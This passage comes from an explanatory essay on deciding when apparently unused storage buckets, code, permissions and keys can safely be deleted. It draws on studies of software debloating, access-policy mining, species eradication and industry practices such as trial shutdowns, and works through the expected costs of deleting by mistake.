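False retention can also do damage when a tool removes only part of a feature. When CovA was set to keep only gzip's decompression function, it left fragments of the compression code behind. A user who asks this version to compress a file loses the original and gets no compressed file. A job that moves files into a bucket could do the same harm if someone deleted the bucket and the job erased the originals without checking that the copy had worked.

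### Testing with other people's programs

In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) tested ten tools on 20 programs. On programs of medium and high complexity, the tools produced a passable result 22 per cent of the time. They also ran the debloated programs on generated inputs to look for differences from the originals. Of all attempts, 13 per cent produced a program that was both correct and robust.

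The 87 per cent figure is closer to the chance that a clean-up goes wrong somewhere. It is not the share of deletions that were mistakes, because one bad deletion among thousands can break a program, and some attempts may have failed for reasons unrelated to the choice of code. If a company deletes 200 buckets and each has a 1 per cent chance of being needed, the chance of at least one mistake is also 87 per cent, assuming the mistakes are independent.

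Brown and colleagues separate code that nobody needs from code that only some users need. Most compilers already remove much of the code nobody needs, so many debloating tools target the other kind, where deleting code that one user doesn't need can remove something another user does. The usual tests can't detect this if they cover only the first user's needs.

Soto-Valero, Durieux and colleagues (2020), in *Coverage-Based Debloating for Java Bytecode*, tested whether programs that use a library still worked after its apparently unused code was deleted. Their tool, JDBL, recorded which parts of a library ran during the library's own tests and deleted the rest. It succeeded on 211 of 395 library versions, removing 68 per cent of their compiled code. The researchers then collected 988 programs that use these libraries and substituted the smaller versions. Of the programs with at least one test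 that used the library, 81.5 per cent still compiled and passed all their tests.

The other 18.5 per cent failed, although every smaller library had passed its own tests. The true share of programs harmed is probably higher, since a program's tests may not reach the missing code. Still, removing two-thirds of the code caused no visible problem for most programs. How good that result is depends on how many programs use each library. If each program had an independent 18.5 per cent chance of failing, a library used by five programs would have a 64 per cent chance of breaking at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because programs that use the same library will often need the same missing code.

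Soto-Valero and colleagues also found that the tools that record which code runs miss some uses. Suppose a piece of Java code only stores the number 42 under a name. When Java compiles a program that uses the name, it copies the number into that program and drops the reference. The tools then record no use of the original code, but the program won't compile again without it. JDBL combines reports from four recording tools to catch as many of these missed uses as it can.

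### Permissions cut back to what the log shows

Security teams try to give each person only the permissions their work requires. One method is policy mining, in which a program reads a log of past requests and writes rules that would have allowed them. A false removal here means that the system refuses a legitimate request.

*The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) tested a method of deriving access rules from logs, using four logs that Amazon had released for a competition in 2013. The logs held only about 7 per cent of all possible requests. The rules allowed at least 40 per cent of the legitimate requests held back for testing, and in some cases 80 per cent, so they refused up to 60 per cent of them. They allowed fewer than 5 per cent of the requests they should have refused.

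Cotrini and colleagues count this as saving at least 40 per cent of an administrator's work, since the administrator still has to decide the cases that the log barely covers. The rules are reasonable as a first draft for somebody to review, but they would cause serious problems if a company enforced them without review. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) likewise recommends its mined rules as a starting point for administrators, and *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that no mining method is completely accurate.

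*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a more cautious method, which did much better. It starts from the rules a customer of Amazon's cloud has already written and tightens them only in ways that keep their structure. In the paper's example, teaching assistants can read every file in a course's storage bucket. According to the log, they have opened a few students' work in the folder for the autumn term. The tightened rule allows that whole folder, because a rule listing only the files in the log would block the assistants from opening any file a student later handed in under a new name.

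The tightened rules allowed every request in a test set that the researchers had held back, while permitting up to 99 per cent fewer kinds of action. But held-back requests include only the kinds of use that occurred during logging. In the teaching example, the log comes from a practice session before term, when nobody appeals against a grade. If appeals needed an extra permission, the method would remove it and the test wouldn't detect the mistake.

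Excess permissions are also common. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the permissions of 789 small cloud applications with what their source code could use, and found that 47.7 per cent had more than they needed. On average, an application had about 419 permissions and needed 1.55. In one, a function that only listed tasks could also delete them.

Because so few permissions are needed, nearly every removal would be correct even if the evidence were poor. Suppose a company removed every permission with no recorded use, and its log missed 60 per cent of the needed ones. On these averages, only about one removal in 450 would be a mistake. An administrator could truthfully report that 99.8 per cent of the removals were correct, even though the typical application would have lost more than half of the permissions it needs and many would have stopped working.

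### Errors and the length of the log

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, are among the few to measure how the length of observation affects the error. They used 16 months of logs from a software company, covering 4.7 million actions by 38 people on Amazon's cloud. They left out automated programs, whose behaviour was so regular that rules for them were easy to write.

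For each test, they wrote rules from one stretch of the log and applied them to the next. This imitates a real removal better than a test on randomly chosen entries would, because people's work changes over time. They scored the rules on a scale that combines both errors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Days of log used | Score |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9963 |
| 15 | 0.9985 |
| 30 | 0.9993 |
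| 45 | 0.9991 |
| 60 | 0.9987 |

In these figures, longer logs generally led to fewer wrong refusals but more unneeded permissions, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The method mattered more than the length of the log. Sanders and Yue compared their newer method with a simple rule from their 2018 paper, *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, which grants each person exactly the actions they were seen to take. That rule had done well when both kinds of error counted equally. In the later comparison it scored 0.927, using logs of between 3 and 120 days. The newer method generalises from a person's characteristics and the type of action. With 30 days of log, it wrongly refused fewer requests than the simple rule did with 120.

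However, the scoring favours rules that refuse rare actions. Sanders and Yue counted a request every time somebody made it, so an action repeated a thousand times a month had a thousand times the weight of one taken once. The average person took 9,138 actions in the first month, so rules that wrongly refused one of them would still have allowed 99.99 per cent.

Counting each kind of action only once gives a quite different result from the same data. The average person used 66 kinds in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the whole 16 months. A one-month log would therefore have included fewer than 40 per cent of the kinds of action that people eventually used. Some of the rest belonged to projects that had ended or not yet begun, so not every missing action was a current need. But the 16-month average also includes people who were active for only part of that time, so the gap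 was larger for those who stayed.

The way requests were counted probably also explains much of the contrast between Sanders and Yue's results and those of Cotrini and colleagues, who blame their high rate of refusals on logs that held only 7 per cent of possible requests. Sanders and Yue's 4.7 million entries could have covered at most 1 per cent of the 510 million combinations they considered possible. The two papers define a possible request differently, but a sparse log doesn't have to produce a bad score if most of the requests being scored are repeats.

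### Purged files and tape archives

Supercomputer centres often free space on their fastest disks by deleting files that nobody has opened for a set number of days. In *Exploiting User Activeness for Data Retention in HPC Systems*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used usage records from the American supercomputer Titan to compare this fixed limit with a rule that kept files longer if their owner was active on the system. They counted later requests for files that each rule would have deleted. For the same amount of space freed, the second rule reduced these requests by up to 37 per cent.

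That figure compares two rules and doesn't measure what share of the deleted files anyone needed. It is still a reason to check whether the owner of the bucket with no reads in 90 days has been active elsewhere. An unread bucket is riskier to delete if its owner runs jobs every day than if its owner hasn't logged in since spring.

A wrong guess does much less harm at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Its LHCb experiment keeps all its datasets on magnetic tape and copies the popular ones to disk. *Disk storage management for LHCb based on Data Popularity estimator* (Hushchyn, Charpentier and Ustyuzhanin, 2015) describes a way to predict from each dataset's history which disk copies can be deleted. If a prediction is wrong, physicists have to wait for the data to be read from tape, but they don't lose any.

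### Yeast genes and the adult thymus

About 80 per cent of single-gene deletions in baker's yeast have no obvious effect when the yeast is grown in a rich broth. Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, grew the altered strains under many other conditions, including exposure to drugs and other stresses. Across 1,144 tests, 97 per cent of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

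At least 96 per cent of the genes that looked dispensable in the broth therefore mattered in at least one condition. Watching the yeast for longer in the same broth wouldn't have revealed most of this. The result depends on how strict the tests were, because with so many tests some effects will appear by chance. If a harmless deletion had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing harmful in each test, it would have a 68 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,144 tests. A measurable effect can also be small, and a gene whose loss only slows growth in the presence of one drug is needed much less than one whose loss is fatal in every condition.

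The second case is the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone that produces immune cells called T cells. It is most active in childhood and shrinks with age, and surgeons sometimes remove it from adults to reach the heart. Kooshesh and colleagues (2023), in *Health Consequences of Thymus Removal in Adults*, compared patients whose thymus had been removed with similar patients who had chest surgery but kept theirs. Within five years, 8.1 per cent of those without a thymus had died and 7.4 per cent had developed cancer, compared with 2.8 per cent and 3.7 per cent of those who kept it.

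The study was not randomized, so differences in the patients' health before surgery could account for part of the gap. But when the researchers tested a smaller group years later, the patients without a thymus were producing fewer new T cells, which makes it more plausible that removing the thymus caused harm. A surgeon who followed patients for only a few weeks would have seen almost none of this. Even after five years, most patients without a thymus were alive and free of cancer, so researchers could detect the harm only by comparing large groups.

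### Why the rates differ

The false-removal rates in these studies run from zero to more than 90 per cent, and the variety of conditions observed accounts for much of that range. Chisel and Blade kept only what a fixed set of tests required, and had the highest rates. CovA roughly halved Cov's rate by assuming that code near the tested parts was probably needed too, though it kept more than twice as much useless code. The yeast experiments instead added new conditions. For a storage bucket, a quarter that includes an outage, an audit and a year-end can reveal more about what is needed than two years of ordinary weeks.

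Longer observation helps when it captures new kinds of use. Sanders and Yue's score barely changed between 7 and 60 days because people mostly repeated the same actions, although the number of different actions kept growing for months.

What the researchers counted as harm may matter just as much. Suppose that in the first month of Sanders and Yue's data, when 17 people were active, the company had wrongly removed one permission that one person used once. The error rate could be any of these:

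| What is counted | Share affected |
|---|---|
| All requests | 0.0006% |
| Each person's different kinds of action | 0.09% |
| People | 6% |

If that one request would have started the monthly payroll, all 17 would have gone unpaid. Bilal and colleagues counted lines of code, many of which matter only in an emergency, while Soto-Valero and colleagues counted programs that failed a test. Because these are different measures, their respective results of 71 and 18.5 per cent do not show that JDBL is four times as safe as Blade.

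None of these rates applies directly to storage buckets, but a company with old logs can measure its own rate as Sanders and Yue did. It lists the buckets that had gone 90 days without a read by some date at least a year ago, then counts how many somebody has read since. If 14 of 200 have had real reads, the 90-day rule would have been wrong about at least 7 per cent of them. The true rate could be higher, because the count leaves out unread emergency copies and any reads the log didn't record. The company should also check what those 14 buckets contained, since one tax archive could matter more than 13 folders of old test results.

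## Deciding when the evidence is enough to delete

Whether to delete a bucket depends on how likely it is that someone needs it, what the company gains by deleting it, and what the company loses if the deletion is a mistake. A 5 per cent chance that someone needs the bucket may be acceptable if it holds thumbnails but reckless if it holds tax records.

### The deletion threshold

Let q be the remaining probability of need, G the gain from deletion and L the loss if the bucket turns out to be needed. The company gets the gain either way but suffers the loss only if the bucket is needed. On average, deletion pays when

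q × L < G

In other words, q must be below G/L.

Suppose a company pays $20 a month for each of two storage buckets and would keep them for about four more years if it didn't delete them. Deleting either one would save about $1,000. One is a cache of resized pictures. If someone deletes it by mistake, a program can rebuild it, but the website will be slow for an afternoon, which would cost $5,000. The other holds the only copy of some customer records, and losing those would cost $1 million.

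Neither bucket has been read in 90 days. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being needed at the start of that period, and a needed bucket would be read at random times, about once every 30 days on average, each now has about a 5 per cent chance of being needed.

| Bucket | Gain from deletion | Loss from a mistake | Threshold for q | Expected loss at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture cache | $1,000 | $5,000 | 20% | $250 |
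| Only copy of customer records | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | $50,000 |

The same empty log justifies deleting the cache but not the records. Before deleting the records, the team needs to reduce the odds that they are needed by a further factor of about 50. If the log misses even one needed bucket in 100, the probability that the records are needed can't fall below 1 per cent from that starting point, so an empty log wouldn't be enough, however long a period it covered.

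L should be the average loss for the users the log would have missed. A daily user would have shown up in the log within 90 days, but an auditor who opens the bucket once a year probably wouldn't have, and may lose far more than the daily user if the bucket is deleted.

### Counting the gains

Deleting the bucket saves its storage fees, which are the easiest gain to count because they appear on a bill. It also saves the time engineers would spend moving the bucket when the company changes provider and working out what it is for at every clean-up. Three hours of an engineer's time a year can cost as much as the storage.

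Data in a forgotten bucket can also leak. If the customer records have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a leak that would cost $2 million, deleting them saves an expected $2,000 a year. Over four years, that raises the gain from deletion from $1,000 to $9,000 and the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. The chance that someone needs the records is 5 per cent, well above that threshold, so keeping them is still better. If the chance of a leak were 1 per cent a year, the gain would be $81,000 and deletion would pay.

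However, the company might remove most of that risk by moving the records to an encrypted offline archive. It should compare deletion with the best available way of keeping the records, which may be much safer than leaving them where they are.

Privacy law can add to the gain from deleting data or settle whether to delete it. European data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than their purposes require, while other laws require them to keep certain records for years. A team that doesn't know which rule applies should find out before it estimates anything.

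### What another month of watching is worth

Even when deletion pays, waiting may pay more. Delaying by a month costs the company a month's savings, here $20. In return, the team may see a read and avoid a mistake. If d is the chance that a needed bucket shows a read in the next month, the expected benefit of waiting is

q × d × (L − G)

The formula subtracts G because a team that discovers someone is using a bucket keeps it and gives up the savings. The table applies the formula to the two buckets, where d is 63 per cent.

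| Months without a read | Chance the bucket is needed | Benefit of another month, cache | Benefit of another month, records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | $120 | $30,000 |
| 4 | 1.8% | $45 | $11,000 |
| 5 | 0.7% | $17 | $4,200 |
| 6 | 0.2% | $6 | $1,600 |
| 8 | 0.03% | under $1 | $210 |
| 10 | 0.005% | under $1 | $29 |
| 11 | 0.002% | under $1 | $11 |

The cache passed its threshold before the third month ended, but the team should still wait until the fifth month to delete it, when another month of waiting is worth less than the $20 it costs. The team should wait until the eleventh month to delete the records. Losing them would cost 200 times as much as losing the cache, but this adds only six months to the wait because each month without a read cuts the risk by almost two-thirds.

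That result depends on a single rate of use and a log that records every read. If some users read the bucket only once a year, the risk falls much more slowly. If some never appear in the log, further watching can stop helping while deletion is still too risky, in which case the team should keep the bucket.

Looking only one month ahead can also mislead the team. Suppose it is October and the only plausible user left is a tax program that runs in January. November's log won't help the team decide, so they should weigh the benefit of seeing January's log against the drawbacks of waiting until the end of that month.

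### When to stop looking for weeds and ants

Conservation managers face a similar choice after they try to wipe out an invasive species. If they stop searching too early, survivors may spread again, but searching after the species is gone wastes money. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that managers often rely on rules of thumb, such as two years without a detection for animals and three to five for weeds.

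Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, called the idea of being sure that a weed has gone "fanciful", because seeds survive in the soil and surveys miss plants. They rejected the usual limits of a 1 or 5 per cent chance of error as arbitrary, and instead calculated how many years of blank surveys would minimise the net expected cost. This is the cost of the surveys plus the cost of wrongly declaring the weed eradicated, multiplied by the probability of that error. Rout, Salomon and McCarthy (2009), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, credit them with being the first to treat the declaration as a decision about costs, and adapt their method to use Solow's test on the dates of past sightings.

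Sakamoto, Kumagai and Goka (2017), in *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant*, applied the cost method at two sites in Tokyo, Tokai and Jonan. Each month of management, including the surveys, cost 40,000 yen. They estimated that a false declaration would cost about 60 times as much at Tokai and 88 times as much at Jonan.

| | Tokai | Jonan |
|---|---|---|
| Last ants found | Month 21 | Month 26 |
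| Cheapest month to stop | Month 33 | Month 36 |
| Expected cost of stopping then | 534,000 yen | 512,000 yen |
| Month when eradication was 99% certain | Month 38 | Month 42 |
| Expected cost of stopping then | 662,000 yen | 621,000 yen |

At both sites, the cheapest month to stop happened to be the month when the probability of eradication reached 95 per cent. With a different loss, the percentage would have been different. But the cheapest month at Tokai stayed between 30 and 35 for any loss between 25 and 200 times the monthly cost. A rough estimate of the loss may therefore be enough to decide how long to watch, if each further look greatly reduces the risk.

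Sakamoto and colleagues nevertheless advised waiting for 99 per cent certainty, because monitoring was cheap and they couldn't predict how far surviving ants might spread. At Tokai, the five extra months cost 200,000 yen and reduced the expected loss by about 72,000 yen. The wait would have paid for itself only if a false declaration cost nearly three times their estimate. A cost that high is plausible because the ants can travel in people's cargo, but accepting it means judging how reliable the estimate is, which the calculation didn't do.

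### When to give up on an unseen tiger

A mistake has the opposite consequence when the unseen species is one that people want to save. In *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species*, Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues (2008) considered a reserve where managers may not have seen a Sumatran tiger for years. Each year they can protect the site, survey it, or give up and spend the money elsewhere.

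In the model, a surviving population has a value of about 175 a year, compared with 19 for protection and 11 for a survey. The tigers have a 10 per cent chance of dying out each year without protection and a 5.8 per cent chance with it. If they are still there, a survey has a 78 per cent chance of finding them, while managers only protecting the site have a 1 per cent chance of noticing them.

The best plan is to protect the site first, survey it if the tigers stay unseen for long enough, and give up if the surveys find nothing. On these figures, ten years of protection without a sighting still leave about a 53 per cent chance that tigers are present. One blank year of surveying then lowers that to about 17 per cent. The ten years without a sighting provide little evidence because managers would hardly ever have seen the tigers even if they were there.

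*A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)* (Chadès, Pascal and colleagues, 2021) describes the mathematics. After each year, the model updates the probability that the tigers survive, then selects the action with the best expected result over all future years. The value of a survey therefore comes from the better decisions it may lead to.

Researchers were surprised by how long managers should keep protecting a species they couldn't see (University of Queensland, 2008). Chadès said managers should probably give up on a site after failing to find the species there for seven or more years. That figure depends on the species' value, its risk of extinction and how easy it is to find, so it isn't a general rule for tigers or for buckets.

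Keeping a bucket usually costs little compared with losing something important, as with protecting the tigers. Tracing the bucket's possible users is like a survey, because it costs more than watching the log but may reveal much more. It is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone the log can't show needs the customer records. If a search that would find 80 per cent of such users found none, the chance would fall only to 0.2 per cent, still above the 0.1 per cent threshold. The team would keep the records whatever the search found, so the search isn't worth paying for. A search that would find 95 per cent could justify deletion, but it would be worth only about $500 because the team gains so little by deleting the bucket.

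Ignoring the chance of a miss can lead to poor decisions. In *Allocating conservation resources between areas where persistence of a species is uncertain*, McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues (2011) extended the model to two tiger populations. When the species was very hard to see, plans based on the assumption that managers always knew whether tigers were present did up to 90 per cent worse. A script that treats every bucket with no observed reads as unused also ignores the chance of a miss.

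### A thousand deletions

If a company deletes 1,000 buckets, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being needed, it should expect five mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.3 per cent.

The clean-up can still be worthwhile. If all 1,000 buckets are picture caches, the company gains $1 million and loses about $25,000. But if even one mistake would be unacceptable, the company needs a much stricter limit for each bucket. To have a 95 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 deletions, it needs an error probability of about one in 20,000 for each.

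New Zealand has the same problem with bovine tuberculosis, which it is trying to eradicate from wild possums in about 800 separate zones. Managers may declare a zone free of the disease once the estimated probability that it is free exceeds 95 per cent. Nugent, Gormley and colleagues (2018), in *Roll-Back Eradication of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) From Wildlife in New Zealand*, calculate that if every zone only just met that standard, the chance of all 800 being free would be practically zero. They accept this because treating a few zones again costs less than making sure that every zone is free. Managers also keep testing cattle and deer after declaring a zone free, so they can find zones where the disease remains.

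By 2018 managers had declared 174 zones free. Nugent and colleagues expected the disease to have reappeared in five to ten of them by then, but it had reappeared in none. If the errors were independent, the chance of no reappearances would be below 1 per cent, so luck is a poor explanation. Managers had declared many zones free only when the estimated probability of freedom was well above 95 per cent. The estimates were probably also too pessimistic, since they relied on the same computer model and the managers had capped its predictions at 90 per cent before adding the survey results.

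A shared assumption can also be too optimistic, which is much more dangerous. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the company's log omits an entire kind of read, and that if it does, all 1,000 buckets are needed. The expected number of mistakes is still five, but the company will make either none or 1,000. Its staff might restore five buckets in a day, but losing 1,000 at once could close the business. Adding up the losses as if each mistake happened alone would badly underestimate the harm.

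Deleting in small batches gives the company a chance to find a shared error early. If a faulty log has hidden the users of 30 per cent of the buckets, a random batch of 20 is almost certain to include at least one of those buckets. But the company must wait after each batch for long enough that users would notice a missing bucket. If the hidden users run their programs only in January, a company that deletes one batch a week from the start of October will delete about 260 buckets before it sees any failures.

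### Fixed limits or expected costs

Some people would forbid any irreversible deletion unless the chance of error is below a fixed limit, such as 0.1 per cent, while others would compare expected costs in each case. Ramsey and colleagues describe the same choice in eradication programmes. A fixed limit is easy to understand but arbitrary. Minimising expected cost is sound in theory, but it requires managers to put a price on harms such as lost biodiversity or a damaged reputation.

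The main argument for a fixed limit is that the estimated loss is often the least reliable number in the calculation, and it may come from the person who wants to delete the bucket. If an engineer doesn't know what the customer records are and puts the loss at $10,000 instead of $1 million, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent. A deletion with a 5 per cent chance of error then passes. A fixed limit below 5 per cent would have prevented it, however confident the engineer was in the estimate. The limit matters most when nobody can undo the deletion, whereas a company that wrongly keeps a bucket can still delete it next year.

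Those who favour expected costs can reply that a fixed limit also puts a price on mistakes, and applies the same one to everything. A limit of 0.1 per cent makes sense if a mistake costs 1,000 times as much as a correct deletion saves. For 1,000 picture caches, each with a 5 per cent chance of being needed, that limit would give up about $750,000 in net savings to avoid about 50 slow afternoons. It would also allow a deletion that saves $1,000 but has a 0.09 per cent chance of destroying records worth $100 million, an expected loss of $90,000. In New Zealand, Nugent and colleagues found that the best limit was below 95 per cent in zones where surveys were expensive compared with treating the zone again, and above 95 per cent where surveys were relatively cheap.

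Ramsey and colleagues try to combine the two approaches with a method that chooses the limit from the costs but adds a penalty for uncertainty about them. The penalty is larger for managers who are more averse to risk. A company could more simply set separate limits in advance for caches, ordinary working files and sole copies of records, basing each limit on expected costs. This would keep most of the benefit of comparing costs and prevent the easiest abuse, because the people who want to delete something couldn't change the limit that day.

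Neither approach works without a reliable probability. By the rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 past deletions of similar resources without a mistake to show that a deletion rule is wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time, and it must have waited long enough for any mistakes to come to light. Few companies will have such a record for irreplaceable files. For such files, companies should require more evidence than a log that shows no use, such as a verified second copy or confirmation from someone who knows what the files are for, or they should make the deletion reversible to reduce the loss.

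## Disabling a resource before deleting it

A *trial shutdown* makes a resource unavailable but recoverable, so that the team can see whether anything fails. It can reveal dependencies that monitoring would miss however long it ran. For example, a program might write a report every night to a bucket whose log records only reads, so the writes never appear in the log. If the team blocks access to the bucket, the program crashes that night, and whoever expects the report in the morning may ask where it is.

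Because a log has blind spots, finding no use in it can lower the probability that a resource is needed only so far, to 4.8 per cent in the earlier example. Disabling the resource and getting no complaints can lower it further. If a shutdown would expose 80 per cent of the users the log can't show, the probability falls to about 1 per cent.

A shutdown also helps with activity that isn't need, because a virus scanner won't fail when the bucket is gone.

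### How Meta deletes unused data

SCARF, Meta's deletion system, looks for whole types of data that nobody uses, such as a database table. It runs every day and takes each type through the same steps:

1. It searches Meta's code for references to the data and checks counters of production reads, which leave out backup traffic.
2. If it finds no use, it files a ticket telling the responsible team that the clean-up will go ahead.
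3. After a set time without objections, it blocks all reads and writes. Any program that tries to use the data gets an error.
4. After a further period of monitoring, it deletes the data.
5. If the deletion was a mistake, engineers may be able to restore the data from a backup, as long as one still exists.

Meta describes the blocked period as a dry run for the deletion. The block covers writes as well as reads, which matters because the counters in the first step count only reads.

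In one year SCARF removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems. It doesn't wait for the team to acknowledge the ticket, because Meta wanted the process to handle more deletions than people could approve by hand. The drawback is that an unread ticket counts as consent, so safety depends mainly on the code search, the counters and the blocked period.

Meta's engineers rarely report that SCARF missed a real use, and more often report that it counted something as used when it wasn't. But Meta gives no error rate, and at this scale even a rate of one in a million would mean about 13 mistakes a year. Engineers can also shorten the waiting periods, which leaves less time for a failure to appear.

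SCARF also has to shut things down in the right order. Meta warns that if engineers delete data before they delete the code that writes it, the code may create new data, and they will have to clean up again.

### Scream tests and planned outages

Many engineers call a trial shutdown a "scream test". Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025) describes one from nearly a decade earlier, when the company was preparing to move its own computing to the cloud. Microsoft's engineers didn't always know who owned a server, so they turned servers off and waited for someone to complain. They had expected to find a few unused machines, but found that about 15 per cent of all their machines were unused and didn't need to be moved.

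Microsoft doesn't say how many owners complained or how many servers it turned off by mistake, so we can't tell much from the 15 per cent figure about how reliable the test was. The same review found machines that people needed for only a few days a month or at busy times of year, which a short test could easily have missed. Microsoft now considers the method crude. It keeps better records of who owns what and reviews its machines every six months.

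Red Hat's *What is your Linux server hardware decommissioning process?* describes a gentler version. Staff notify the people affected, back up the whole system, and then unplug the server from the network but leave it running. After two weeks, they shut it down and disconnect the power. The author has had to reverse the process several times because somebody needed a file at the last minute.

Google's Chubby system provides locks, which stop two programs from changing the same thing at once. Google meant to keep Chubby, but it was so reliable that Google started taking it offline on purpose to discourage people from depending on it too heavily. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that when a service works better than promised, people come to rely on its actual performance.

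A company could likewise block each of its older buckets for an hour every few months. Long before anyone proposed deleting a bucket, some owners would then learn that their programs depend on it. An hour is enough to reveal a website that reads the bucket all day, but an hour chosen at random has only about a one-in-24 chance of catching a nightly job.

### Indexes that queries cannot see

Database administrators can test whether an index is needed without deleting it. MySQL, another widely used database program, introduced "invisible" indexes in version 8.0. Queries can't use an invisible index, but MySQL keeps it up to date, so an administrator can make it visible again at once, whereas rebuilding a deleted index on a large table can take a lot of work. MySQL's *Support for INVISIBLE indexes* quotes users who had asked for the feature so that they could check whether an index was safe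 to delete.

After an index is disabled, there may be few obvious signs that it was needed. According to MySQL's *Invisible Indexes*, queries that refer to the index by name fail with an error. Other queries still work but may run more slowly, and the evidence appears in performance statistics, the slow query log and MySQL's query plans. An administrator who waits for complaints may hear none, even if a report now takes an hour longer.

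The trial also doesn't test whether an index is needed to enforce uniqueness, because an invisible unique index still stops two rows from having the same value. If that is the only reason anyone needs the index, the trial will show no problems however long it lasts, and duplicates will start to appear only after the administrator drops the index. PostgreSQL's usage counter doesn't count uniqueness checks either, so a count of zero followed by a trial without problems would be no evidence about whether uniqueness enforcement is needed.

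### The recovery period as a second observation window

Many systems keep deleted resources for a while so they can be restored. If nobody can use the resource during that time, the recovery period is also a trial shutdown, and a team that watches for failed attempts to use it has a second chance to discover that it is still needed.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) blocks all use of an encryption key for 7 to 30 days before deleting it, because deletion makes everything encrypted with the key permanently unreadable. The default is 30 days. Customers can set up an alarm, described in AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion*, that notifies them when someone tries to use the key, so they can cancel the deletion.

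Use can go undetected in this second window too. Some keys come in pairs, and anyone with a copy of the public half can encrypt files without contacting Amazon. AWS warns that the alarm can't detect this. People could go on encrypting files that nobody will be able to open once the private half is deleted.

When a server attaches an encrypted disk, its hardware stores a usable copy of the disk's own key and doesn't need the main key again until someone restarts the server or reattaches the disk. AWS says a busy disk can run like this for months or years without any recorded use of the main key. Disabling the main key wouldn't interrupt the disk either, so neither the log nor the trial might show that the company's main database depended on the key. AWS therefore tells customers to check for disks and disk copies that use a key before deleting it, no matter how long ago its last recorded use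 was. Restarting the server during the trial would also expose the dependency.

For ordinary user data, Google's *Data Integrity* recommends "soft deletion", which hides data from normal use before destroying it, commonly after 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. People report or detect most account hijackings and cases of lost or damaged data within 60 days, so Google doubts that a longer delay helps much. But its study of 19 data recoveries found that the hardest cases involved small-scale damage or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software's release.

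The table shows, for some of these periods, how often a scheduled job that can't appear in the usage record would go undetected, even if every failure led to a complaint.

| Trial or recovery period | Length | Misses monthly use | Misses quarterly use | Misses yearly use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS payment keys (default) | 7 days | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| Red Hat's network disconnection | 14 days | 54% | 85% | 96% |
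| AWS encryption keys (default and longest) | 30 days | 1% | 67% | 92% |
| Google's longest common delay | 60 days | 0% | 34% | 84% |
| AWS payment keys (longest) | 180 days | 0% | 0% | 51% |

AWS handles payment keys in a separate service, where the waiting period before deletion can be 3 to 180 days. A team that needs longer can disable a key before scheduling its deletion. AWS suggests leaving the key disabled until the team has confirmed that no program expects it.

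### What a quiet shutdown proves

Teams usually shut down a bucket because its log already showed no recent reads, so most buckets with frequent users are never shut down. With the earlier mix of weekly, monthly, quarterly and yearly users, a 30-day shutdown would identify 84 per cent of needed buckets picked at random, but only about one in eight of those that had just gone 90 days without a read, because nearly all of those have yearly users. Google's 60-day figure has the same limitation, since it comes from data that many people use every day.

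If the log records a yearly job's reads, watching for 90 days and then disabling the bucket for 30 is little better than watching for 120 days. Disabling the bucket helps mainly with uses the log doesn't record. Thirty days is ample for the program that writes a report every night, but to catch an unrecorded yearly job, the bucket has to stay disabled for a full year, plus a few days in case the job runs late. At $20 a month, keeping the disabled bucket for that year costs $240.

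A program may also fail without anyone telling the team. Many programs are built to handle failures, so one that can't read the bucket may quietly switch to an older copy. Even someone who notices the failure may know only that a report is missing. They have to find out that the report came from a bucket, that somebody blocked the bucket on purpose, and who that was.

Suppose a program that runs once a month needs the bucket, and the team blocks access for two weeks. The program has a 46 per cent chance of running in that time. Suppose also that if it runs, its failure has an 80 per cent chance of being visible, and that a visible failure has a 75 per cent chance of being reported to the team before the deletion. The trial then has only about a 28 per cent chance of revealing the program. If the chance that such a program needs the bucket was 5 per cent beforehand, two weeks without a report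 lower it to 3.7 per cent.

Extending the trial to a month would lower it to about 2 per cent. An alarm on refused requests could work even better, because it doesn't depend on complaints and also catches programs that switch to another copy. If the system allows it, the team should also put its contact details in the error message.

Testing resources one at a time can also mislead a team when one resource is a fallback for another. Suppose two buckets hold the same file, and a program reads whichever one is available. The team blocks the first for a month, restores it, and then blocks the second. Nothing fails in either trial, so the team deletes both buckets, and the program fails. If the team had kept the first bucket blocked while testing the second, it would have seen the program fail before deleting anything.

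A trial is still valuable for important data, because it can turn a permanent loss into a temporary failure. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone needs the bucket of customer records from the previous section, and a trial would reveal 70 per cent of such needs. Discovering a need during the trial might cost $5,000 in disruption, instead of $1 million in lost records. But if the trial reveals nothing, the chance that someone needs the records is still about 1.6 per cent, far above the 0.1 per cent at which deleting them would be worth the financial risk. The team should keep the records, though it could leave access blocked to reduce the risk of a leak.

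### When the trial itself does harm

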